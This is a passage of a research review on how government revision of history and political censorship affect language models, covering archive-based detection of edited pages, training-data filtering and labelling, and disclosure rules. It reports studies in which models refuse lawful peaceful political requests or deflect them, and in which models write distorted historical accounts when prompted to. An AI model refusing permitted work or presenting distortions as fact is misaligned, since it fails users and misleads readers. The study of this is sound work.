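In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested political refusals more directly. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but not the same petition in China.

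The four American models also refused 22.9% of requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. Chinese regulation of AI companies can't easily explain that difference.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Among pro-government requests, they refused 23.6% of those for opinions and 53.7% of those for organising. State media that praises the government would not obviously teach a model to refuse help with a pro-government rally. A rule against organising people would explain the refusals better, and Chinese censors are known to target posts that could lead to collective action. But Liu and colleagues can't say which stage of training caused the refusals.

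When the test was repeated in Chinese, the models refused outright less often and evaded more often, for example by directing the user to official channels. Evasive responses made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A researcher who removed only explicit refusals would leave these evasive responses in and might mistake them for the effect of pro-government text.

American companies' models differ from one another too. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models with requests for political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the models refused 34% of the requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4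 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country.

Large developers train on much of the same public web, so differences this large probably come mainly from tuning or guardrails. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning supports this explanation. When the model refused to write flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.

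### Favourable answers in every language

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a model that favours a government in all of them. For example, *Model Audit* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 0.59 for favouring China more in Chinese than in English, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference. The score is low because the model's English answers were already very favourable, and described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". Waight and colleagues had earlier found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did to 99% of the questions, in both languages.

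A similar slant in both languages could come from tuning, or from pretraining on so much Chinese text that it affects the English answers too. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone. They would need the model as it was before tuning, or an experiment that varies the source text and the tuning separately.

Waight and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of source text and tuning in their Llama experiment. Changing the source text while keeping the tuning the same changed the model's answers. The effect was smaller when they kept the source text the same and changed the language of the tuning. At least in a small model, both the source text and the tuning affect how favourably it describes a government.

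### Languages with few independent publishers

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Tibetan and Uyghur seem to fit, but the 37-country comparison doesn't include them because it covers only official national languages. The closest cases in it are probably Turkmen and Tajik, also small languages from countries with very little press freedom.

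Judging by Li and colleagues' figures, Uyghur would be a good language to test, since state media supply a far larger share of its pages than of Chinese ones, mostly from controlled outlets. But a model's answers in Uyghur may not be more favourable to the Chinese government than its answers in Chinese, because a model trained on very little Uyghur text may rely more on what it learned in English or Chinese.

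Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on Uyghur text, one with text from the controlled outlets and one with the same amount from other publishers. They would then ask both about the same events in Uyghur, Chinese and English. People who read Uyghur well should grade the answers, because the models usually used for grading may not understand the language well enough.

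## Detecting revised history in sources and in models

Anyone who suspects that a government has revised history can compare old and new copies of a source, or ask a model about the events. Comparing copies can show exactly which words changed and roughly when, but only if somebody saved the old copy. Asking a model shows what answers users now get, but rarely why they get them.

### Removed pages in an archive's index

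The New York Times counted more than 8,000 missing federal pages using the websites' sitemaps. As the newspaper acknowledged, live sitemaps cover only the present, so they can't show whether earlier administrations removed as many. Sitemaps also can't distinguish deleted pages from moved ones.

WS-DL's *Establishing a Baseline by Administration for the Takedown of US Government Webpages* (2025) tries to supply the missing comparison. WS-DL, a group at Old Dominion University in Virginia that studies web archives, tested one website, samhsa.gov, run by the federal agency for mental health and addiction services. Old sitemaps were little help. The Wayback Machine had saved no copy of the main one before 2019, and none around the 2021 inauguration. Another list had lost 787 pages between January and February 2025, but many of them had only moved.

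The researchers therefore used the Wayback Machine's index, which records the address, time and status code of every saved copy. A status code is the number a web server returns to report the result of a request. A code of 200 means the server sent the page. Codes in the 300s redirect the browser to another address, and codes in the 400s and 500s report errors.

For each of four inaugurations, the researchers listed the items, including pages, PDFs and videos, that the server had sent successfully before the new president took office. They then counted those whose latest copy, about a month into the presidency, showed an error. They left out redirects.

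| New president | Items saved before the inauguration | Items gone a month later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009 | 10,781 | 0 | 0% |
| Trump, 2017 | 23,145 | 25 | 0.108% |
| Biden, 2021 | 173,088 | 26 | 0.015% |
| Trump, 2025 | 559,091 | 365 | 0.065% |

WS-DL concludes that the Trump administrations deleted 6 to 10 times as much as Obama's or Biden's. The table doesn't fully support this. The 2017 rate is about 7.2 times the 2021 rate, but the 2025 rate is only about 4.3 times the 2021 rate. A ratio to 2009 can't be calculated because the 2009 rate is zero.

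The number of saved items also grew 52-fold between 2009 and 2025, which makes the rows hard to compare. At the 2021 rate, a sample of 10,781 items would lose 1.6 on average, and about one in five such samples would lose none. The zero for 2009 is therefore weak evidence that Obama's officials deleted less than Biden's. A deletion appears in the index only if a crawler later returns to the address and records the error. If crawlers returned less often in 2009, they missed deletions they would catch today. The larger recent archive may also contain more obscure files that officials rarely touch, which would lower the later rates.

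On this one site, both Trump administrations removed a larger share of items in their first month than Biden's did. But the index contains no text, so the test doesn't show what the items were about.

Counts of edited pages also depend on how many pages are monitored and which ones. Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports that the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) recorded 371 important changes to federal websites in the first 100 days of Trump's first term and 632 in the same period of his second. But EDGI monitored more than 25,000 pages in 2017 and only 4,429 in 2025, so the raw count rose 1.7-fold while the number of changes per 100 pages rose almost tenfold, from 1.5 to 14.3. The rate may overstate the increase because EDGI chooses which pages to watch, and a short list of pages that seem likely to change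 will give a higher rate than a long one. The real increase is probably between the two figures.

### Pages that return with different wording

When an agency rewrites a page, the server still returns status code 200, so a search for errors won't find the change. But some pages go offline before the rewritten version appears, which leaves a trace in the index.

In early 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took thousands of pages offline to comply with new executive orders. A judge soon ordered the agency to restore them. In *Coming Back Differently*, Frew, Nelson and Weigle (2025) searched the Wayback Machine's index for addresses whose HTTP status had changed from 200 (available) to another code and back, and found 8,824 candidate pages. They then compared each page's text from around 1 January with its text from around 1 March.

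Most of the pages, 7,257, were unchanged. Up to 1,569 had changes that the agency did not announce. The true number may be lower, because the program meant to ignore menus and sidebars missed some of them. The edits were mostly small, with a median of 14 words deleted and 4 added.

On 957 of the pages, the "last updated" date in the page's code was wrong. One page was still dated 8 January after a whole section was removed between 24 January and 10 February. A developer who relied on these dates to tell old text from new would mistake the edited version for the original.

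The samhsa.gov method left out redirects, so it would have missed the many CDC pages that redirected to a few holding notices instead of returning errors. These included 1,730 pages from the CDC's network for tracking infections in hospitals, all of which led to the same notice. A better program would check whether many addresses had suddenly begun to lead to the same place.

Officials can also change datasets without taking them offline. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared the descriptions of more than 200 federal health datasets with archived copies. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025) reports that nearly half had changed between January and March 2025, and only 15 of those noted the change. Most of the edits replaced "gender" with "sex". In a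 quarter of the altered datasets, this made the description more consistent, because it had already used both words for the same data. In others, the edit could mislead readers, because a column relabeled "sex" may still contain answers about gender.

These edits concern health, not history, but a ministry could change a page about a massacre in the same way. The researchers could find the edits only where an archive had saved the earlier text.

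### Comparing versions

To detect rewriting on a page that never went offline, somebody has to compare its text from different dates. EDGI built a program called Scanner to do this. The Internet Archive saves the pages on EDGI's list every day, and Scanner reports changes to their code, visible text or links. People then review the changes and discard routine ones, such as new links to recent news. EDGI's *Federal Environmental Web Tracker About Page* lists the changes they keep: substantive changes to content, changes that affect tone or emphasis, and changes to certain links. According to EDGI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the team catalogued over 900 important changes that year while monitoring over 5,000 pages.

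The Wayback Machine's public Changes tool, based on EDGI's software, highlights the words that differ between two saved copies of a page. Its calendar is shaded to show how much the page changed on each date. WS-DL's *A Glimpse into How AI Tools Can Enhance the Way We Study* (2026) points out that the calendar measures the amount of change, not its importance. Adding "voluntary" to one sentence about 1654, as Russian officials did in a textbook, would barely show up on the calendar.

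A language model could help by judging whether an edit alters the meaning. In early experiments at Old Dominion, a model could find and describe changes across a set of saved pages, but it needed guidance to separate important changes from trivial ones. WS-DL notes that nobody has a large collection of page changes that people have labelled as significant or not. Without one, it is hard to measure how often such a model is right.

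The saved copies can also be misleading. When a news site loads its stories separately from the page, an archive may combine a page from one date with stories from another. Researchers found nearly 15,000 saved copies of CNN pages from 2015 and 2016 whose parts were more than two days apart. Some copies made months apart displayed the same top headline, so someone comparing them could wrongly conclude that CNN had left a story in place for months.

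Archives can also lose track of what they hold. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) followed 16,627 saved pages in 17 public archives for 14 months. Four archives changed their web addresses without leaving a way for programs to find the new ones. Those four held 1,981 of the pages, and the researchers never found 20 of those pages. A historian who needs to prove that a page once existed is safer with copies in more than one archive.

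The choice of baseline also affects what a comparison finds. Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*, examined changes during Trump's first presidency, which they note were often legal and escaped public attention. Frew, Nelson and Weigle (2025), in *Temporally Extending Existing Web Archive Collections for Longitudinal Analysis*, went back further and assembled 1,220 pages with copies from 2008, 2016 and 2020. On 87% of the pages that lost terms under Trump, the Obama administration had added those terms. A comparison starting in 2016 would therefore show deletions where one starting in 2008 would mostly show a return to earlier wording.

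Deleting a term still made the page less accurate if officials had added it because the evidence for climate change had grown stronger. Comparing versions of a page shows both wordings and roughly when it changed, but someone has to check each wording against the evidence.

A pattern of edits across many pages is better evidence of a policy than a single edit. Frew and colleagues looked for agencies that had repeatedly removed the same terms across their websites. They found many examples at NOAA, the National Institutes of Health and the workplace safety agency, but none at 17 of the 30 agencies, including NASA.

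Wikipedia is easier to check because it stores nearly every version itself. Its editors also use programs, trained on editors' past decisions, that estimate how likely a new edit is to be reverted, so they can review the riskiest edits first. These programs work well for vandalism, but one trained on Croatian Wikipedia while partisans controlled it might have learned to flag the corrections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of blocked editors found that looking for suspicious accounts or links also produces many false leads. With a fork such as Ruwiki, researchers can match version numbers to find exactly which articles its staff changed, but not which changes were distortions.

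### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1,000,000 web pages about the past have changed, and 1,000 of the changes are distortions. The others are corrections, updates and spelling fixes. A program catches 95% of the distortions and wrongly flags only 2% of the other changes:

| | Distortions | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
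| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags are right, which is 4.5%. The program is quite accurate, but ordinary changes outnumber distortions so heavily that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. In general,

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of changes that are distortions, *c* is the share of distortions that the program catches, and *f* is the share of other changes that it wrongly flags.

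The program would still save a lot of work, because people would have to read only 22 flagged pages to find each distortion, instead of about 1,000 changed pages. At five minutes a page, one person could check all the flags in a little over 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. But a developer who deleted every flagged page without checking would lose 21 sound pages for each distortion removed.

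Catching more distortions would hardly make the flags more accurate. Even if the program caught all 1,000, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

Researchers can also narrow the search to events that a government is known to dispute. Suppose this leaves 10,000 changed pages, and 500 of the changes are distortions. The same program would give 475 true alarms and 190 false ones, so 71% of its flags would be right. But researchers would miss the other 500 distortions, which are on subjects that nobody thought to check.

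All of these numbers are invented, and the real share of distortions is unknown. It can't be calculated from EDGI's catalogue, because EDGI doesn't report the total number of changes it saw, and an important change isn't necessarily a distortion.

### Questioning models about contested events

Comparing sources can't show what a model learned from them. To find out how models describe disputed events, Ortu and colleagues built a test called HistoricalMisinfo from their 500 pairs of factual and distorted accounts.

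The researchers used a language model, Gemma 3, to turn each event into 11 kinds of request that people might make, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact check. They put the resulting 5,500 requests to five models. Three other models read each answer alongside the two accounts and judged, by majority vote, whether it was closer to the factual one.

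The researchers then repeated the test with requests that pushed for the distorted version, for example by telling the model to write from a patriotic viewpoint or to challenge the mainstream Western account. These are the shares of answers that the judges found non-factual:

| Model | Neutral requests | Requests for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
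| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The right-hand column shows how readily the models follow instructions. A model could have learned exactly what happened at Kyshtym and still write the Soviet version for a user who asks for it. Some users would have good reasons to ask, such as preparing a lesson on propaganda, but others would want to publish the answer as fact. Developers can influence this behaviour through tuning. The answers to neutral requests are better evidence of how revised sources affect the models, because the user hasn't suggested which account to give.

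### Answers that leave out the worst facts

The judges also classified the non-factual answers by type. Answers that presented the distortion as simply true made up only 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 4.2% of Mistral's.

More often, the model mentioned the event but omitted or softened its worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". These answers made up 54.5% of the failures for GPT-4.1-mini, 49.2% for DeepSeek and 44.3% for Mistral. For GPT-4.1-mini, that is roughly 6% of all answers to neutral requests. Grok-3-mini's most common failure, at 44.7%, was instead to treat the two accounts as equally valid.

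Readers can easily miss an omission, since every sentence in the answer may be true. Omissions are also hard to score fairly, because an 80-word museum label or a 280-character post has to leave out most of what happened. Both were among the kinds of request with the highest failure rates, along with debate arguments and commemorative speeches. Fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters had the lowest. Length probably explains some of that difference. The debate request also asks for a paragraph on each side. A model that writes only those two paragraphs has done what the user asked, but the judges can still fail it for false balance.

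A model can also seem to omit history that it never learned. Answers about 50 events in Guinea failed 38% of the time, compared with 11% for 75 events in Germany. Far more has been written in English about Nazi Germany than about Guinea under its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good English sources leaves models more open to other accounts, but the models may simply not have learned what happened.

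A follow-up question could help show whether a model left out a fact or never learned it. For example, a model might write a museum label about a massacre without giving the death toll. If it gives the right number when a researcher asks for it directly, it had learned the fact and left it out. If it can't, the fact may have been too rare in its training text for the model to learn.

### How far to trust the scores

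No professional historians helped build the test or check its results. The researchers wrote the reference accounts from scholarly and archival sources, mostly in English or from Western academic literature, and they acknowledge that their perspectives affected what they included. At least one entry needs correcting, because its title dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960 but its factual account gives 1968.

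The events are also concentrated in a few places: 84% come from China, Russia and the Soviet Union, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines. The United States and the United Kingdom have only two each, so the test can't show whether models describe these democracies' misdeeds as frankly as those of authoritarian states. Iran has the highest failure rate of any country, at 53%, but that figure is based on a single event, and Estonia's 49% is based on three.

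The judges often disagreed. One found 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral requests non-factual, and another found 28%. All three ranked Grok-3-mini best and Mistral worst on neutral requests, so those two positions are fairly secure. The judges disagreed much more about the requests for distortion. GPT-5-nano failed 72% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 95% of Qwen3-32B's, which suggests that GPT-4.1-mini resists better, but Gemma's ratings reversed that order, failing 90% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and 80% of Qwen3-32B's. All the judges found that most answers complied, but their ratings don't establish which model complies least.

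To check the judges, the researchers had five people mark 30 of the 27,500 neutral answers. The judges' majority verdict matched the people's about 86% of the time, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The five were graduate students in language technology, so they may have missed the same subtle distortions as the judges.

The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Mistral-7B has only 7 billion parameters, and the GPT and Grok models were reduced versions even in 2025. A larger model would probably contain more information about Guinea and might do better on neutral requests. It's harder to guess how it would respond to requests for distortion, because a model can follow such an instruction even when it has the correct facts. The test also doesn't compare languages, so it can't detect gaps like the one researchers found between Chinese and English answers about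 China.

### Repeating the test

HistoricalMisinfo shows how five models answered at one point in their development. It doesn't show whether models are getting worse, or whether any government caused the failures. Mistral's rate is three times Grok's, but the two are from different companies and differ in size, training text and tuning, so the gap doesn't show a change over time. A model could also fail because its sources have always been poor.

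Drift is a change in a corpus, so tests of models can show only its effects, and only if researchers repeat the tests. They could give the same requests to each new model from one developer, with web search turned off. They should keep the old answers and have the same judges mark old and new ones together, since a stricter judge could otherwise make the newer model look worse. They should also keep some of the events secret, because HistoricalMisinfo is public and its accounts could end up in the training text of the models it is meant to test.

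Small changes could easily be due to chance. Suppose a developer's old model gives non-factual answers about 12% of 500 events and its new one about 15%, with one answer for each event. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A rise of 3 points is less than twice that, so it would be weak evidence of a real change. Using all 11 kinds of request would give 5,500 answers from each model, but it wouldn't provide 11 times as much information, because a model that doesn't know about an event will tend to fail on several of them. Comparing the models event by event would help more, since both face the same easy and hard cases.

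An average over 500 events could also hide the effect of one revision. Comparisons of sources show what a government removed and when, so researchers could use them to write more specific questions. For example, NCERT removed a mention of the ban on the RSS after Gandhi's murder from an Indian textbook. Researchers could ask each new model what the Indian government did about the RSS after the murder, and check whether the answer mentions the ban. This is much easier to mark than the overall slant of a textbook chapter. They would also need similar questions about facts that NCERT kept, in case the newer models were worse at Indian history in general.

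If the models stopped mentioning the ban but still mentioned the other facts, the cause could be either the training text or the tuning. Researchers could narrow down the cause by studying a developer that publishes its corpora and untuned models, as the Allen Institute for AI does. They could count the pages in each corpus that mention the ban, and use phrase matching or memorization tests to look for the revised textbook's wording. If those pages had become rarer and the untuned models had also stopped mentioning the ban, drift in the training text would be a likely cause. If the untuned models still mentioned it, tuning would be the better explanation.

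## Filtering, labelling and keeping old versions

A developer who learns that a government has changed part of the historical record can remove the affected text before training, or keep it and label it with its source and date. Removing text is easy and common. Labelling preserves more information, but researchers have mostly studied labels as a way to speed up training, so the evidence that they help with altered historical records is indirect.

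### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, is a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. Its developers filtered Russian state propaganda from its training data and know of no earlier model whose developers did this.

The TildeOpen developers first removed whole websites, whatever their language. Their blocklists included Russian state outlets that the EU has banned since 2022, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* describes compliance with these bans as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

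The remaining Russian text still contained propaganda against Ukraine and the West, so the developers filtered it again by topic. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, such as "army", "front" and "offensive". They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

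Tilde's developers treated Russian differently because Russian law punishes dissent, with up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. They argue that writers in the model's other languages can express a range of views. This is doubtful for Turkish, one of the model's 34 languages, because Waight and colleagues placed Turkey in their lowest category of press freedom. Tilde did not filter Turkish text by topic.

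A topic filter can't distinguish propaganda from honest history. A Russian historian's article on the Katyn massacre and an article blaming Germany for it share much of their vocabulary, so the filter would probably remove both. Suppose that 1,000 Russian pages and 1,000 pages in other languages cover an event, and the filter removes 90% of the Russian ones:

| | Russian pages, official account | Russian pages, independent | Official share in Russian | Official share in all languages |
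|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900 | 100 | 90% | 50% |
| After filtering | 90 | 10 | 90% | 17% |

These invented figures assume that 100 of the 1,000 pages in other languages also carry the official account. The filter leaves the official share of Russian pages unchanged and only gives the other languages more weight. This helps if the model relies on those languages when answering questions in Russian, but Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama suggests that the remaining Russian pages could still have a strong influence.

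Tilde has not tested the filter's effect. Training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, which the developers say ruled out training comparison models. They also did not systematically check the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of its languages, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Training two much smaller models, one with the filter and one without, would have given some evidence of the filter's effect using far less processor time.

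### Whose selection is it?

One objection to this kind of filtering is that it replaces a government's selection with a developer's. In TildeOpen's case, governments also made part of the developer's selection, since EU and Latvian authorities decided which outlets to ban. The two selections still differ, because Tilde published its method, other developers can use the unfiltered text, and nobody goes to prison for disagreeing with Tilde. But someone who uses a chatbot built on the model won't know which subjects the developers removed text about.

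The filter most harms independent writers in Russian, including exiles and people in other countries. The Russian state has tried to keep their work from readers, and a topic filter keeps it out of the model's training data as well. Tilde's developers acknowledge that strict filtering may also have removed forums and other public discussion that reflect Russian society and culture.

A developer could filter by wording instead, with the phrase matching that Waight and colleagues used to find scripted news in Chinese. This would keep the work of independent historians who write in their own words. But it requires a large collection of official texts, and it would remove some pages that quote those texts at length to criticise them.

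### Labelling text with its source

Most corpora record each page's web address, but developers usually discard it before training, so the model is trained on official statements and survivors' memoirs with no record of where each came from. In *metadata conditioning*, the developer puts a label, such as the website's name or the publication date, in front of each document.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled each page with its website's domain name during the first 90% of training. The model learned to predict the page but not the label, by minimising

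loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *c* is the label and *x*ᵢ is the page's *i*th token. For the last 10%, they removed the labels so that the model would also work without them. This step was necessary. A model that had seen only labelled text scored 28.8% on a hard science test without a label, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

Labels could help with history. Suppose half the pages about Zburevsky Kut put the bay in Ukraine and half put it in Russia. Without labels, a model can do no better than give each country a probability of 50%. With labels, it can learn to predict "Russia" after Ruwiki's address and "Ukraine" after Wikipedia's, so training favours keeping the two accounts separate.

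Gao and colleagues measured general ability, not knowledge of contested events. After training on 160 billion tokens, their labelled 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for an unlabelled model. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled one. The researchers trained each model only once, but labels also helped at other model sizes and with other corpora.

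Labels also affected the answers when the researchers put a web address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A user could perhaps get a state's account of a war by adding the address of its news agency. But most people won't add an address, and the model's answers to them may still mix the accounts. The chatbot's developer could add one automatically, but would then be choosing a preferred source for every question.

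Whether a label speeds up training depends on its type. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested web addresses, labels for educational quality, and labels for topic and format, and found that only web addresses made training faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels could help if they were detailed enough, but that combining two helpful labels brought no further benefit. A simple label such as "state-controlled" or "independent" might therefore do little to speed up training, though it could still help a model distinguish between two accounts.

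Labels are easy to add, since the addresses are usually already available. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes labelling each training example with its type, language, domain and source, so the method is practical beyond small experiments. But labels can make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial languages and found that training with labels hurt performance when prompts were short, because the models became worse at inferring the type of text from a few words. Many questions about history are one line long, so developers should check whether the same happens with real text.

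The closest evidence on rival national accounts comes from news. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping labels during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit on news text over adding them only when asking a question. Web addresses probably helped most because they can reveal a page's country and publisher. *MAPLE* suggests adding publication dates too, so a model could tell which president a page refers to. Dates could also help it answer questions about what officials said in a particular year.

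### Whether a model learns which sources to trust

A label shows where a claim came from but not whether it is credible. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model could infer a source's reliability without being given it.

The researchers further trained an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, replacing their names with made-up aliases. Some training documents stated who an alias was, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and each of these began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings, so they had no meaning before this training. One tag always preceded identities that fitted the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and the other always preceded identities that didn't.

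The researchers then trained the model on new aliases, some with each tag, but without questions and answers to show which were right. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if they had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It shrank when the tags were less consistent, and it was noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

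The researchers could not explain one result that doesn't fit the rest. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a third tag that it had never seen than with the reliable one.

This kind of learning could make a model less accurate about history. A state news agency may report football results, weather and appointments accurately every day and lie only about a few massacres. A model that rated the agency on its whole record would rate it as reliable, and might then treat its claims about the massacres as true. The model also can't compare a source with what actually happened, only with the rest of its training text. In a language where official accounts dominate, an honest historian could therefore appear unreliable. A developer might reduce both problems by labelling sources separately for each subject, but someone would have to decide which sources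 are reliable on which subjects.

### Training on several versions of a page

A source label can't separate the old and new wording of a rewritten page, because both have the same address. A developer could instead keep both versions and date them. They would first group all saved copies of a page by address, merge identical ones, and record the first and last dates a crawler captured each wording. The copies could come from old Common Crawl files, Wikipedia's page histories and the End of Term Archive.

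The developer could then put the versions in one training document, in date order. A model can predict most of the second version by copying the first, so its largest errors should fall on the words that changed, and it would learn most from those words. After training on both editions of NCERT's politics textbook, for example, a model might be able to say that the RSS was banned and that NCERT later removed its mention of the ban.

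Keeping every version in full would waste a lot of training, since many revisions change only a few words, as on the CDC's restored pages. Repeating a 1,000-word page to record such an edit would also double the weight of the unchanged text. A 100-word extract from each of the two versions would add 200 words instead of 1,000. The developer would have to exempt these extracts from deduplication.

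Dates don't show why a page changed, so a model could treat a correction as a cover-up. It may be more likely to miss a real cover-up, because most updates to web pages are routine and a model that learned to favour the latest wording would also favour a government's revision. Some old text should stay deleted, such as a false accusation or the FBI's "Wanted" page for someone it no longer seeks.

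The labelling experiments don't settle whether dating each version would work. *MAPLE* only proposes testing publication dates, and Gao and colleagues used domain names as labels, which would be identical for both versions of a page. Cheng and colleagues' study of old Wikipedia copies shows the risk of mixing undated versions, since a model can end up matching the old ones. A direct test would train one small model on undated versions and another on dated ones, then question both about a page's old content, its current content and what actually happened.

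### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done any of this unless it publishes its methods. The Allen Institute for AI and Tilde do, but most large companies publish much less.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

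| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Pages from the developer's own crawlers | Collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Total amount of text | One of three ranges |
| Each source's share of the mix | Nothing |
| Individual pages | Nothing |
| Live search results | Nothing, unless the model learns from them |

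The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one developer could have used 10,000 times as much text as another in the same range. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges instead of precise figures. The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets.

The rules on domains also have a large gap. The Commission counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its web pages from there must name the dataset but none of the websites in it. A developer that uses only part of a large dataset must describe in general terms how it chose that part, but doesn't have to list the sites or topics it removed.

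The EU requirement to publish summaries of training content took effect in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to do so for older models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to lack one.

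The researchers grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss open model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. The grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how varied or accurate its sources are. The image company Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

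The summaries the researchers had found by August 2026 would have been little help to anyone studying revised history. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form calls for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl also didn't say which crawls they used. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a model's training text could have included the Justice Department's deleted press releases about the Capitol attack.

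## Should models favour older or more varied sources?

Developers can't check every page about the past, so they might use a simple rule to weight sources. They could give more weight to older text, because a recent revision cannot have changed it, or to claims that many different sources support. Each rule helps in some cases but can also lead a model to favour a distortion.

### What older text protects against

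Text written before a revision doesn't contain it. An Indian politics textbook printed in 2021 still mentions the ban on the RSS, whatever NCERT has done to later editions. A saved copy of a web page keeps its wording when the live page changes. Older texts may also have been written closer to the events. Someone writing about a famine ten years afterwards could question survivors, which may be impossible today.

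These advantages are greatest when a developer knows what a government changed and when. The developer can then use the last version from before the change. Giving all old text more weight is a much broader policy, and it would bring back errors that historians have since corrected. For example, until Masaryk helped expose the forged Czech poems in the 1880s, many books treated them as genuine medieval work.

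### Katyn

The Katyn massacre shows how badly favouring older sources can go wrong. German forces announced in April 1943 that they had found mass graves of Polish officers. Within two days, the Soviet government replied that German troops had shot the prisoners in 1941. Its secret police planted documents at the site to support that date, and in January 1944 a Soviet commission blamed Germany. Moscow kept to this false account until 1990, and censors in communist Poland suppressed other accounts.

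Official accounts from Moscow have changed twice since the war:

| Date | Official account |
|---|---|
| 1943–1989 | German forces shot the prisoners in 1941 |
| 1990–2010 | The Soviet secret police shot them in 1940, on Stalin's orders |
| 2026 | "A German trace is evident", according to a state-run society |

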